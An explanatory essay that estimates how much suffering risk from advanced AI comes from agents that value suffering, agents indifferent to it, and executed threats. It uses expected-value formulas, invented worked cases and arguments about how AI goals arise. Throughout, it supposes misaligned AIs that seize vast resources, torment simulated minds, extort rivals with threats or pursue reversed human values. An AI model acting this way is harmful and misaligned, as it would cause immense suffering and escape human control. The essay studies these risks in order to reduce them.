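# How much of suffering risk comes from agents that value suffering rather than ignore it

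## What is the difference between valuing suffering, ignoring it and threatening it?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk that the future will contain far more suffering than all of Earth's history so far. Most of the writing on the subject concerns powerful artificial intelligence, because an AI that controlled vast resources could cause more suffering than any human ruler has. It might do so because it wanted the suffering, because it did not care about it, or because it had threatened to cause it and the threat failed. Nobody has measured how the total risk divides among these three causes. Baumann (2018) put a version of this question first on his list for further research in *A typology of s-risks*.

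### S-risk, expected suffering and two kinds of goal

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) gives the usual definition of an s-risk, which requires severe suffering in an astronomical amount, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The total would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude. Baumann does not count animal farming as an s-risk that has come true, even though the meat industry killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020, a figure DiGiovanni cites in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*.

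A mostly happy future can still contain an s-risk. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an early essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on the problem, gives the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones. This is an s-risk even though there are ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. The essay's own definition is relative, in that the suffering must be significant compared with the future suffering one expects anyway. That makes it awkward for comparing sources of suffering, since one source could stop counting as an s-risk merely because another turned out larger, which cannot happen under the absolute definition.

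Expected suffering is the amount of suffering in each possible outcome, multiplied by the probability of that outcome and then summed:

$$E[S] = \sum_i p_i S_i$$

A motive can matter even if few agents would have it, because expected suffering also depends on how much suffering each of those agents would cause. Suppose one outcome has a 1 in 10 chance of happening and contains 10^15 miserable lives, while another has a 1 in 10,000 chance and contains 10^20. The first adds 10^14 lives to the expected total and the second adds 10^16, so the second contributes a hundred times as much despite being a thousand times less likely.

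A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one it wants only because it serves another goal, as most people want money. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls terminal goals "final" and argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, great intelligence alone would neither stop an AI from wanting others to suffer nor make it want this.

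### Baumann's three classes

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental s-risks arise when suffering is a by-product of an efficient way to get something else. Factory farming on a cosmic scale would be an example, because the producers want cheap meat and the cheapest method happens to cause misery. Agential s-risks arise when an agent harms others on purpose, as a sadistic dictator with advanced technology might. Natural s-risks involve suffering that no powerful agent causes, such as wild animals starving and eating one another on a great many planets. Natural s-risks are not relevant to a comparison of motives, and Baumann finds them less worrying anyway, since there is no sign that such suffering is common in the universe.

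The agential class includes both agents that want suffering and agents that use it, or the threat of it, as a tactic. Most of Baumann's examples involve wanting harm, whether from sadism, hatred of an outgroup, or vengeance for real or imagined wrongs. But he also includes agents in an escalating war who threaten worst-case outcomes to make the other side yield. DiGiovanni likewise includes both kinds. He says an AI could have suffering as "either an intrinsic or instrumental goal", and AIs in conflict might create it as a tactic even though none of them wants it.

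"Agential" is a usable name for harm done on purpose, but the category is too broad for estimating risk because it combines wanting suffering with threatening it. The chance that an AI wants suffering depends on how its goals formed, while the chance that it carries out a threat depends on how it bargains and what its rivals believe. Many threats could be carried out even in a world without sadists. In 2016, the Center on Long-Term Risk had already made a similar distinction between suffering that arises from indifference and suffering that one faction threatens in order to extort a more compassionate one. Separating threats from the rest of the agential class leaves three sources to compare: valuing suffering, indifference to it and executed threats.

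Another advantage of sorting by motive is that it covers s-risks nobody has thought of, since they too would involve an agent that either wanted the suffering or did not. Baumann calls his scenarios informed guesses and warns that all of them together might account for only a small fraction of s-risks, with the rest unforeseen.

### One act, three motives

If an AI simulates people in enough detail that they feel what happens to them, and they are in agony, Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mindcrime". *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) explains mindcrime as harm done inside an AI's own thought processes when these contain simulated people who suffer.

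An AI that is indifferent to suffering can cause it while pursuing another goal. For example, it might simulate a war with millions of humans to predict how they behave, and they would suffer as people in wars do. Removing the pain would take effort or make the predictions less accurate, and nothing in the AI's goals gives it a reason to accept either.

The AI might instead have a rival that cares about people. It demands some of the rival's territory and threatens to torment simulated people if the rival refuses. The rival refuses, and the AI starts the simulation, perhaps to make its next threat believable. It would much rather have had the territory. DiGiovanni points out that an AI in such a conflict has an incentive to avoid this outcome, which is worse for all parties after the fact.

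Or the AI runs the simulation because it wants these people to suffer. It may want everyone to suffer, or only people it thinks deserve it.

Someone inspecting the computers might find the same program running in all three cases. The agents differ in whether they would stop if the suffering no longer served any other goal. The first AI would switch to a painless simulation that predicted just as well and used slightly fewer resources. (If both versions used the same resources, an indifferent agent would have no reason to prefer either.) The AI that made the threat would stop if nobody would ever learn whether it kept its word and no later bargain depended on it. The AI that wants the suffering would reject the painless simulation even though it used fewer resources.

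Baumann's incidental class also includes agents that would prefer a painless method but won't give up anything else to use it. They would switch to a painless method even more readily than an indifferent agent would, so the suffering they cause belongs under indifference. A threatening agent may also have committed itself in advance, say by building a machine that punishes refusal automatically. The machine then inflicts suffering even though the punishment no longer serves any purpose. That suffering still comes from a threat if the agent would not have built the machine had threats never influenced anyone.

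### Sadism and spite

In the sense relevant to s-risks, sadism is a terminal preference for more suffering, at least in some contexts. This is broader than the everyday meaning because it doesn't require enjoying others' pain, so it can cover an AI, which might feel no pleasure. The preference can be unconditional or depend on a belief that the victim deserves to suffer. Someone who wants a criminal to suffer more than deterrence requires therefore has a sadistic preference, even if they take no joy in it.

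Spite is a related idea. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines agents as spiteful if, "at least under some conditions, they are intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents ...". Its examples are a general wish to thwart others, vengefulness towards those who have done wrong, and hostility to a particular group.

A sadistic agent wants its victim to suffer, while a spiteful one wants to deny its victim what they want, even if they never feel the loss. Suppose one of the simulated people has spent her life on a book that she wants to outlast her. A spiteful AI would delete it after her death because she wanted it kept, but a sadistic AI would get nothing out of deleting it, since she would feel nothing. Suppose another is an ascetic who has chosen a painful life and wants it to continue. A sadistic AI would be glad to leave him in pain, whereas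 a spiteful one would end his pain because he wants to keep it.

Making people suffer usually also thwarts what they want, because people in agony nearly always want it to stop. An AI can also thwart people because being thwarted hurts, which makes it both spiteful and sadistic.

Pure spite does not fit the test neatly. An AI might torment simulated people only because a compassionate rival hates to see it, without demanding anything. It would stop if the rival stopped caring, so strictly speaking it does not value the suffering. But it is not making a threat either, and it is far from indifferent. It makes sense to count this case as valuing suffering, because the AI wants to harm someone as an end in itself. Spite that causes no suffering, as with the deleted book, is outside the comparison.

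Spite can also add to the suffering from threats. Macé and colleagues note that a spiteful agent minds a destructive conflict less, because it counts its opponent's losses as a gain, and so has less reason to settle.

### Hard cases

An AI that takes revenge looks like one that carries out a threat. In both cases, a rival refuses a demand and simulated people suffer for it. But if the AI wants those who defy it to suffer, and would go on when no one was left to deter, the suffering happens because the AI values it. Macé and colleagues make the same distinction between vengefulness and punishing for instrumental reasons. According to a review they quote, people playing economic games take revenge even on partners they know they will not meet again.

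Many agents would both value suffering and use it as a threat. If a week of torment would deter the next rival and the AI continues for a year, the first week counts as an executed threat and the other fifty-one weeks count as valuing. The test sorts amounts of suffering, so a single agent can add to the total for more than one category.

An agent may come to want revenge because the wish was useful. Macé and colleagues suggest that training could favour a spiteful goal because rivals give way to an agent that plainly does not mind what it loses in a fight. This origin does not change the classification, because an agent that wants revenge for its own sake will take it even where there is nothing to gain.

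The two are harder to tell apart in a real system. An AI that never punished anyone would be easy to exploit, so developers will want some punishment, and the same authors say that good tests for separating spite from appropriate punishment still have to be developed. Their suggestions include automated tests of hypotheses about an AI's motives and examining the reasoning behind its punishments. Until such methods work, the test is more useful for defining the categories than for deciding which one a real system belongs to.

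An AI might have a weak taste for cruelty among many other goals. It would spend nearly all its resources on the other goals, and any suffering this caused as a by-product would count as indifference. Suffering would come from valuing only if the AI would still cause it when a painless method worked equally well. That suffering could still be enormous. Sotala and Gloor cite several published estimates, including one that a single star could support 10^25 minds. An AI that gave a millionth of that capacity to cruelty would be tormenting 10^19 minds, about a billion times the number of humans now alive. A weak preference can also settle a choice between two methods that take equal resources, so the AI could make everyone in a simulation suffer without giving up anything.

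Entertainment is harder to classify. Baumann lists it as incidental because future audiences might watch violent simulations whose characters can feel, much as crowds once watched gladiators. That is right if the audience would enjoy the show as much with characters who felt nothing, but if some viewers want the suffering to be real, their share of it comes from valuing suffering.

### Whether simulated people can suffer

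The discussion so far has assumed that the simulated people feel something, and the largest figures depend on that assumption. Only minds that run on computers could plausibly reach 10^25 per star, and if such minds cannot suffer, they add no suffering to the total, however they behave. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) accordingly makes its remarks on artificial minds conditional, and DiGiovanni calls the view that digital minds might suffer philosophically controversial. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, a 2024 analysis of four possible futures, ranks AI suffering as the most significant of the risks it considers. It describes that risk as likely limited to cases where the AI really is conscious, but does not entirely rule out suffering without consciousness.

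Baumann supports the possibility of artificial sentience by observing that several popular theories of consciousness allow it in principle. He also uses an old thought experiment in which chips that do exactly the same job replace the neurons of a living brain one at a time. It is hard to name the replacement at which feeling would stop, which suggests that it would not stop. This argument is persuasive if only a neuron's function matters. Someone who thinks that living tissue also contributes something can reply that feeling would fade gradually, and Baumann grants that the debate is not settled.

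S-risks would not disappear if digital minds turned out to be impossible. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* gives the example of the industrial exploitation of animals, which needs no digital minds. Doubt about digital minds lowers the expected suffering from all three sources, but probably lowers it least for agents that value suffering. An indifferent AI would cause no suffering by running simulations that felt nothing. A threat against simulated people needs only a target who believes they can suffer, so an AI could carry it out in full and hurt nobody. But an AI that wanted suffering, and understood that its simulations felt nothing, would have a reason to look for victims that could suffer, and it could breed animals for the purpose.

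## How can the share of each source be worked out?

A comparison of the three sources has to weigh how likely each kind of agent is against how much suffering it would cause. Estimating the amount of suffering directly is hopeless, since it depends on how many minds a galaxy full of computers could run. Dividing the total among three sources is easier, because it only requires estimating how the sources compare. Three fractions for each source are enough:

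$$E = p \times f \times d$$

Here p is the probability that agents of the relevant kind come to control vast resources. The fraction of those resources that they spend on running minds that suffer is f, and d is how much suffering each unit of resource spent this way produces, relative to the most it could produce. The product E is the expected suffering from that source as a fraction of the physical maximum. If M is the suffering that would exist if somebody used all the resources to create as much of it as possible, the expected amount is M × E. Nobody knows M, but it is the same for every source and cancels out of the shares:

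$$\text{share}_i = \frac{p_i f_i d_i}{\sum_j p_j f_j d_j}$$

For threats, p is the chance that an agent with vast resources makes a threat, is refused, and then carries out the threat. If several agents divide the resources, p is instead the expected fraction of all resources held by agents of the relevant kind.

Two examples from Brian Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering, show how f and d differ. In the first, an AI tries to fill the cosmos with happy minds but builds them slightly wrong, so they live with depression or anxiety. Nearly all its resources go into minds that suffer, so f is close to 1, but d is low because the AI isn't trying to make them miserable. In the second, an AI that wants only paperclips simulates people whenever this is useful, and has no objection to simulating them in unbearable pain. It might use very few resources on these simulations, so f would be small, but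 d could be high. An AI that wanted only suffering would have both f and d close to 1.

### The break-even probability

Suffering-valuing agents (V) and indifferent agents (I) contribute equally when their products are equal. Solving for the probability of the suffering-valuing agents gives the break-even point:

$$p_V^* = p_I \times \frac{f_I\, d_I}{f_V\, d_V}$$

If an AI devotes everything to causing suffering with maximum efficiency, the denominator is 1, so the break-even probability equals the expected suffering from indifference as a fraction of the maximum.

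Suppose an indifferent AI has a 50% chance of taking control, spends a thousandth of its resources on minds that suffer, and produces a thousandth of the maximum possible suffering per unit of those resources. An AI devoted to suffering would then contribute more to the expected total if its chance of taking control were above the break-even probability of 0.5 × 10^-3 × 10^-3, or one in two million.

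### Two invented cases

The inputs in the following table are invented to show the arithmetic. Case A uses the figures just given for indifference. It adds a one in 100,000 chance of an AI devoted to suffering, and a one in 100 chance that a threat is carried out with a thousandth of the resources at half the maximum density. Case B changes only f and d for the indifferent AI.

| Source | Case A: p × f × d | Share in A | Case B: p × f × d | Share in B |
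|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 0.5 × 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 5 × 10^-7 | 3% | 0.5 × 10^-2 × 10^-1 = 5 × 10^-4 | 97% |
| Valuing suffering | 10^-5 × 1 × 1 = 10^-5 | 65% | 10^-5 × 1 × 1 = 10^-5 | 2% |
| Executed threats | 10^-2 × 10^-3 × 0.5 = 5 × 10^-6 | 32% | 10^-2 × 10^-3 × 0.5 = 5 × 10^-6 | 1% |

The ranking reverses because f goes up tenfold and d a hundredfold, which together make the suffering from indifference a thousand times larger. The break-even probability rises by the same factor, from one in two million to one in 2,000. The assumed chance of an AI devoted to suffering, one in 100,000, is above the break-even point in Case A and below it in Case B. The two sources are equal when indifference causes 20 times as much suffering as in Case A, so any larger increase would have reversed the ranking.

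Agents that value suffering cause the same expected suffering in both cases. Their share falls from 65% to 2% only because the total becomes 33 times larger, so a small share is no reason to think that a source is harmless.

Some inputs are much more uncertain than others. The probability of an indifferent AI cannot exceed 1, so correcting the assumed 0.5 could at most double the result for indifference, but its f and d could each be wrong by several powers of ten. For an AI devoted to suffering, f and d are already at their maximum, and nearly all the doubt is about p. The comparison between these two sources therefore depends mostly on how much suffering an indifferent AI would cause and how likely a suffering-valuing AI is. For threats, all three inputs are uncertain.

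### Tomasik's one-in-a-million calculation

Tomasik made a similar calculation to examine whether spreading concern for suffering could backfire if an AI adopted human values and then, through some error, pursued their exact opposite. Such an AI would create as much suffering as possible. He supposed that without such an error, the future will contain, in expectation, 10^-6 of the maximum possible suffering. Concern for suffering could then prevent at most a millionth of the maximum, while the error would add nearly all of it. If the probability of the error is above one in a million, it adds more suffering in expectation than concern for suffering could prevent.

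His 10^-6 serves the same purpose as the break-even probability above, although it covers suffering from every source he counts as the default. Indifference alone gives half his figure in Case A and 500 times his figure in Case B.

The number isn't based on data or a model. Tomasik introduces it with "perhaps" and "say" and calls the calculation simplistic. He takes no firm view on whether concern for suffering does more harm than good, or on whether AIs that narrowly miss human values are more dangerous than other AIs. The calculation establishes only that if the default future contains very little of the possible suffering, then even a tiny chance of an AI that maximises suffering outweighs everything else.

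The condition is more demanding than it looks, because 10^-6 is an expected value, so it has to include unlikely disasters. If there is a one in 100,000 chance that somebody deliberately builds an AI to maximise suffering, the default is already at least 10^-5. Accepting 10^-6 therefore means assuming that all the other ways of reaching maximum suffering have a combined probability below one in a million.

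Baumann's *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021) considers the same premise, that most futures contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum. He sees some force in it, but doubts that the range is as wide as it suggests. He finds it unclear whether expected suffering in different states of the world varies by more than a factor of about a million, once we average over everything still unknown about each state, including s-risks nobody has thought of. The gap between an indifferent AI and one devoted to suffering is a factor of a million in Case A, at the edge of that range, and a factor of a thousand in Case B.

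### What researchers have said about the ranking

In 2017 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented online on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk by Max Daniel. Christiano thought that even a negative utilitarian, whose only aim is to reduce suffering, should care only about optimised suffering, which is suffering produced by an agent that uses its resources to create as much of it as possible. He gave no figures to support this. His conclusion is reasonable if an indifferent AI would cause as little suffering as in Case A, but badly wrong in Case B.

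Christiano also guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than existential risks such as human extinction, and that the available ways of reducing them were perhaps 10 times less effective. DiGiovanni likewise thinks that the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction. These judgements are about s-risks as a whole, so they don't help to divide the total among the three sources.

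Christiano's comment seems to be about agents that optimise suffering to carry out a threat, so it is probably not an argument that agents who value suffering are the main danger. Of the scenarios in Daniel's talk, he thought that only conflict, or something nobody had yet identified, could plausibly lead to optimised suffering. In the same discussion he wrote that almost all s-risks occur because there are civilisations that hate suffering. A civilisation that hates suffering gives its rivals a reason to threaten it with suffering, whereas a sadist would want suffering whether or not anyone hated it.

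The Effective Altruism Foundation, then the parent organisation of the Center on Long-Term Risk, also put threats near the top. The Center's *Our plans for 2020* (2019) says that strategic threats against altruistic values "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". It argues that such threats have been a serious danger before, as in the Cold War, and that advanced AI could make the consequences much worse. This claim is weaker than a ranking, and the same passage recommends work on conflict partly because it is tractable and neglected, which doesn't bear on how much suffering conflict would cause. The plans also list malevolence and near misses among the topics the Center considered very important but left out of its research agenda because they did not fit its scope.

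Baumann is more doubtful about threats. In his paper on worst-case outcomes, he says large-scale threats are very unlikely to materialise. But even unlikely threats can account for a substantial share of expected suffering. In Case A, executed threats have a probability of only 1% but account for a third of the expected suffering.

On the overall ranking, Baumann wrote in his typology, updated in 2022, that the distribution of expected future suffering is an open question. In a public question-and-answer session, a participant asked him why anyone should single out s-risks rather than the risks that involve the most suffering. Baumann agreed that s-risks differ in severity by many powers of ten, and that a definition with a single threshold hides this. He had written about whether to focus on worst cases without reaching a clear conclusion, but he thought it plausible that the worst outcome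 is much further from the median than the median is from the best.

DiGiovanni's overview does not rank the classes numerically either. He considers any given agent unlikely to have the goal of creating suffering, but he also argues that some futures could be far worse than typical ones and that a few factors may account for much of the expected suffering. Both points could apply to agents that value suffering, since their p would be low and their f and d high.

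The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes research that is still mainly about conflict and cooperation between powerful AI systems. Its website now lists a second line of work alongside cooperation failures, on spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness in language models. These priorities are weak evidence about which source is largest, because researchers choose topics partly by what they can change. None of these statements includes separate figures for the three sources, so it is hard to tell whether the authors disagree about p, about f and d, or only about what is worth working on.

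### Averaging over uncertainty

The values of f and d should be averages over all the possibilities. People tend to give a best guess instead, which can change the answer.

If Case A and Case B seem equally likely to be right, the amounts of expected suffering from each source should be averaged across the two cases before the shares are calculated. Indifference then contributes about 2.5 × 10^-4, which is 94% of the total, and the share for valuing suffering is just under 4%. Averaging the two shares for valuing suffering, 65% and 2%, would instead give about a third, because it gives both cases equal weight even though Case B has 33 times as much expected suffering. Christiano made the same point about comparing s-risks with existential risks, arguing that the comparison should use the ratio of the expected values rather than the expected value of the ratio.

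Fairly small doubts about the inputs can matter more than the best guesses. If someone is 98% confident in Case A and gives Case B the remaining 2%, indifference contributes slightly more than agents that value suffering. Doubt can also shift the result the other way. Someone who accepts Case B, but gives a 5% chance to the view that a suffering-valuing AI has a probability of one in 100, should use an average probability of at least one in 2,000, which is the break-even point.

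Baumann's paper on worst-case outcomes suggests describing uncertainty about the amount of future suffering with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve. This fits roughly if the amount is the product of many independent factors, such as how well agents cooperate and what values they have. Baumann measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, the usual index of income inequality, where 0 means perfect equality and values near 1 mean that a few cases account for almost all the suffering. For a lognormal distribution, the coefficient depends on σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. It is 0.52 when σ is 1 and 0.84 when σ is 2.

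The share of expected suffering in the worst outcomes is easier to interpret. For the worst fraction α of outcomes it is

$$\frac{S_\alpha}{S_1} = \Phi(\sigma - z_\alpha)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For the worst 1% of outcomes, z_α is 2.33. Those outcomes hold 9% of the expected suffering if σ is 1, 37% if σ is 2 and 75% if σ is 3. One of the definitions that Baumann offers for "worst cases dominate" is that the worst 1% of outcomes hold more than half of the expected suffering. This happens once the standard deviation exceeds a factor of about ten, a modest amount of doubt for a subject like this one.

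The mean of such a distribution is also well above its median, about 14 times as high when the standard deviation is a factor of ten. Suppose the one in a million that Case A uses for f × d under indifference is a median guess with this much uncertainty. The mean is then about 1.4 × 10^-5, and the share for indifference rises from 3% to 32% even though the median has not changed. If the one in 100,000 for a suffering-valuing AI is also a median guess, it needs a similar correction.

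Baumann concludes that the case for focusing on worst outcomes is moderate, and he notes that his argument concerns outcomes rather than sources. In his view, present-day suffering caused by humans doesn't clearly come from one dominant source, because industrial fishing and insect farming may rival factory farming. The suffering in all three is a by-product, but this is only weak evidence that indifference is the larger source of suffering risk, since nobody today could create optimised suffering on a vast scale even if they wanted to.

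A small fraction of cases can account for most of a total and still contain many different things. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* illustrates this with the frequency of English words. In a standard collection of American texts, just 0.27% of the different words make up half of all the words used, but that is still 135 words. Similarly, the 65% for valuing suffering in Case A could come from many separate routes, from a sadistic dictator to an error in training, none of which is large by itself.

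### Agents with several goals

The calculation so far assumes that the suffering-valuing AI values nothing but suffering. An AI that devoted only a millionth of its resources to cruelty would have an f of 10^-6. If the chance of such an AI were one in 100,000, it would contribute only 10^-11, which is negligible in both cases.

Weak or conditional preferences may be far more common than an exclusive devotion to suffering, though. A one in 10 chance of an AI that spends a ten-thousandth of its resources on cruelty contributes as much as a one in 100,000 chance of an AI that spends everything on it. An AI that wants only the guilty to suffer is a similar case, because its f depends on how many minds it judges guilty and on whether it would create more of them in order to punish them. It is therefore better to divide the class into groups and add up their contributions:

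$$E_V = \sum_k p_k f_k d_k$$

Using a single p for all "sadistic AI" with f = 1 would overstate the total if most of these agents had only a mild preference for cruelty. Limiting p to pure maximisers would leave out the milder agents.

Suffering that a milder agent causes in pursuit of its other goals still counts as suffering from indifference. Suppose an AI spends a thousandth of its resources on cruelty at the maximum density and uses the rest as an indifferent AI would. Its cruelty causes about 1,000 times as much suffering as its indifference in Case A, and about the same amount in Case B. Cruelty could therefore account for nearly all of the suffering this AI causes or only about half, depending on how much suffering indifference causes.

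### Whether extreme suffering counts for more

The formula counts suffering in proportion to its intensity, so ten minds that each suffer a tenth as intensely as possible count the same as one mind that suffers as intensely as possible. Some people reject this. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* describes the view that badness rises faster than intensity. If it rises steeply enough, no physically possible amount of milder suffering would be as bad as a single instance of the worst suffering.

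A simple way to see the effect is to replace d with d^k, where a larger k gives extreme suffering more weight. (This assumes that the differences in d are entirely differences in intensity. Differences that came from packing fewer minds into each unit of resource would need no adjustment.) In Case B, indifference accounts for 97% of the total when k is 1 and 80% when k is 2. When k is 3, indifference falls to 31% and valuing suffering rises to 62%, so the ranking reverses again, this time without any change in what the AIs do.

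An indifferent AI could still cause some extreme suffering, as Tomasik's paperclip example shows. If only the most extreme suffering counted, and a hundredth of the resources spent on minds that suffer in Case B produced it, indifference would contribute 5 × 10^-5, still five times as much as agents that value suffering. Applying this view would require knowing how the suffering an indifferent AI causes is spread over different intensities, which an average value of d does not show.

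There is some evidence that many people give extreme suffering special weight. A participant in Baumann's question-and-answer session cited a small online survey in which Tomasik asked how many extra years of happy life would make one minute of burning worthwhile. More than 40% of respondents would not accept any number of years. The participant admitted that the sample was unrepresentative. Respondents were also weighing suffering against happiness, so their answers are only indirect evidence about how to weigh extreme suffering against milder suffering.

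Someone who is unsure about k cannot simply average over its possible values, because the result depends on the choice of unit. Suppose k is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and compare the worst suffering with suffering a tenth as intense. If the worst suffering counts as 1, the milder kind counts as 0.1 or 0.001, which averages to about a twentieth. If the milder kind counts as 1, the worst counts as 10 or 1,000, which averages to 505, so the milder kind is worth about a five-hundredth as much. Changing the unit therefore changes the answer by a factor of about 25. This problem does not arise with factual doubts, such as those about f or about how intensely minds would suffer, because the maximum M provides the same unit throughout.

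### Linked factors and unknown sources

The three sources may not be independent. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* warns that whatever makes an agent sadistic might also reduce the number of future agents. If so, making sadism rarer could leave more agents to come into conflict. In Case A, halving the chance of a suffering-valuing AI would remove 5 × 10^-6 from the expected total, but if the same change doubled the chance of an executed threat, it would add the same amount back. A source's share is therefore a poor guide to how much suffering working on it would prevent.

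The estimates also leave out sources that nobody has thought of, and the Center for Reducing Suffering points out that these may include the worst. Each would still fall under one of the motives, but nobody can say which. Suppose the known scenarios in Case A supply only a tenth of the expected suffering. Indifference accounts for 90% of the total if everything unknown is a by-product of other goals, while agents that value suffering account for 96% if all of it comes from them.

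Surprises about technology are more likely to increase the share from indifference. A discovery that useful computation nearly always involves minds that suffer could multiply f for indifferent agents many times over, but it would hardly change f for an AI that already spent everything on suffering. To increase the share from agents that value suffering, a surprise would have to affect p, for example by revealing a new way for an AI to acquire that goal.

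## Is valuing suffering a rare goal among those an AI could have?

The main reason for expecting few AIs to value suffering is that few possible goals have anything to do with it. DiGiovanni makes the point briefly: most goals that an agent could have are indifferent to suffering, so most failures to align an AI with human goals are unlikely to produce one that wants more of it. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

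1. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal.
2. Most possible goals do not mention minds at all.
3. A goal of more suffering has to pick out suffering from everything else in the world and then give it positive weight.
4. When developers fail to give an AI the goal they intended, it ends up with a more or less random one.
5. An AI whose developers failed will therefore almost never want suffering.

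### An intelligent AI could want almost anything

Bostrom calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows two minor exceptions, neither of which rules out an AI that wants suffering. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wants to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long.

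Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent mind would understand that cruelty is wrong and stop wanting it. He can appeal to Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Even if Hume was wrong, an AI might have desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over slight pain on any other day. That may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

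If the objection were right, indifferent AIs would probably be rare too, since a mind that saw why cruelty is wrong would presumably also see a reason not to cause suffering through neglect. Both sources of suffering risk would shrink, and the ratio between them might not change much.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a cruel AI is. The argument that such an AI would be rare starts from the second premise, which Bostrom's examples illustrate. An AI might want to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as it can. None of these goals is about minds, and he thinks they would be easier to build into an AI than human-like ones.

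### Measuring rarity in bits

There are infinitely many possible goals, and infinitely many that involve suffering, so we can't find the fraction by counting. A common substitute is a simplicity prior, which gives each goal a starting probability based on the length of the description it needs. If a goal is written as a string of ones and zeros, and each digit is chosen by a coin toss, the chance of getting k particular digits right is 2^-k. A goal that needs k more bits than another is therefore less likely by a factor of 2^k.

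Suppose a goal of more suffering needs 20 bits more than a typical indifferent goal. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, an AI with the cruel goal is about a million times less likely. But an AI devoted to suffering would also cause far more of it with the same resources, and rarity settles the comparison only if it outweighs that gap. The two kinds of AI contribute equally when

$$2^{-k} = f_I\, d_I, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k^* = \log_2 \frac{1}{f_I\, d_I}$$

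Here f_I × d_I is the suffering that an indifferent AI in control would cause, as a fraction of the physical maximum. This fraction is the break-even probability from the previous section. It was a millionth in Case A and a thousandth in Case B, or about 20 bits and 10 bits.

| Extra bits | Weight relative to an indifferent goal | Larger source in Case A | Larger source in Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
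| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | Valuing suffering, about 1,000 times | About equal |
| 20 | 1 in 1.05 million | About equal | Indifference, about 1,000 times |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | Indifference, about 1,000 times | Indifference, about a million times |

Nobody knows the number of extra bits, k, and a best guess would again be misleading. If k is equally likely to be 10 or 30, its average is 20, but the average of the two probabilities is about 1 in 2,000, which corresponds to 11 bits. So someone can treat cruelty in an AI as negligibly rare only if they are confident that k is large.

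An AI with 1,000 random goals is more likely to have a cruel one than an AI with a single random goal, but if it divides its resources equally among its goals, the expected suffering is the same.

### Why more suffering is as simple a goal as less

Nearly all of the extra bits needed to specify a goal about suffering go into distinguishing suffering from everything else that happens in a brain or a computer, which could take a long description. Specifying whether the AI wants more suffering or less takes one bit either way. Under a simplicity prior, an AI that wants less suffering is therefore just as rare as one that wants more.

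This symmetry means that whatever leads an AI to represent suffering in its goals raises the chance of both. It is also why an AI with human values could come to pursue their exact opposite, as in Tomasik's calculation. Sotala and Gloor report that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed avoiding this danger by never trying to represent human values in full. Such an AI would lack the information to work out which states of the universe people consider worse than death, so reversing its goal would not direct it towards any of them. In terms of the prior, his proposal keeps k large for both signs.

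DiGiovanni makes an exception to the rarity argument for similar reasons. Training that almost succeeds in giving an AI human values makes suffering highly relevant to its decisions, and an error can then turn concern into cruelty. Suppose developers have an even chance of building an AI whose goals refer to suffering, and the sign comes out wrong in one such AI out of every 10,000. The probability of an AI that wants suffering is then 1 in 20,000, about fifty times what 20 bits of rarity would suggest. (Both inputs are invented, and how often signs come out wrong in practice is a separate matter.)

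When people choose an AI's goals, two goals of equal length need not be equally likely, and most developers would much rather build an AI that aims to reduce suffering than one that aims to increase it. Sotala and Gloor cite a related argument by Carl Shulman about civilisations that use computers to produce either pleasure or suffering as efficiently as possible. If both take the same amount of energy to produce, even a weak bias towards benevolence could lead to more pleasure than suffering. That would reassure someone who subtracts suffering from pleasure, but it doesn't limit the total amount of suffering.

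To increase suffering deliberately, an AI must have a roughly correct idea of what suffering is. If it identified suffering by the sound of screaming, it might fill space with loudspeakers that play screams and hurt nobody. An AI that aimed to reduce suffering could make the same mistake and silence victims without relieving their pain. Because of this kind of error, fewer AIs would succeed in increasing or reducing suffering than would aim to.

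### Would an AI keep living people in order to hurt them?

A narrower version of the rarity argument concerns people alive today. A goal of filling space with copies of some simple object needs only a description of that object. A goal of making living people suffer would have to identify humans, require keeping them alive or copying their minds, and specify that they should be in pain. Each requirement adds bits to the goal's description, so on this argument an AI with the wrong goals is much more likely to kill everyone than to torment them.

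With enough extra bits, rarity can outweigh any physically possible amount of suffering. If the goal needs 200 more bits than filling space with simple objects, it is less likely by a factor of about 10^60. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that humanity could eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. With 10^25 minds per star, as before, and around 10^11 stars per galaxy, those galaxies could hold roughly 10^43 or 10^44 minds. Even if the AI filled all that capacity with copies of living people in agony, the expected number of victims would be far below one.

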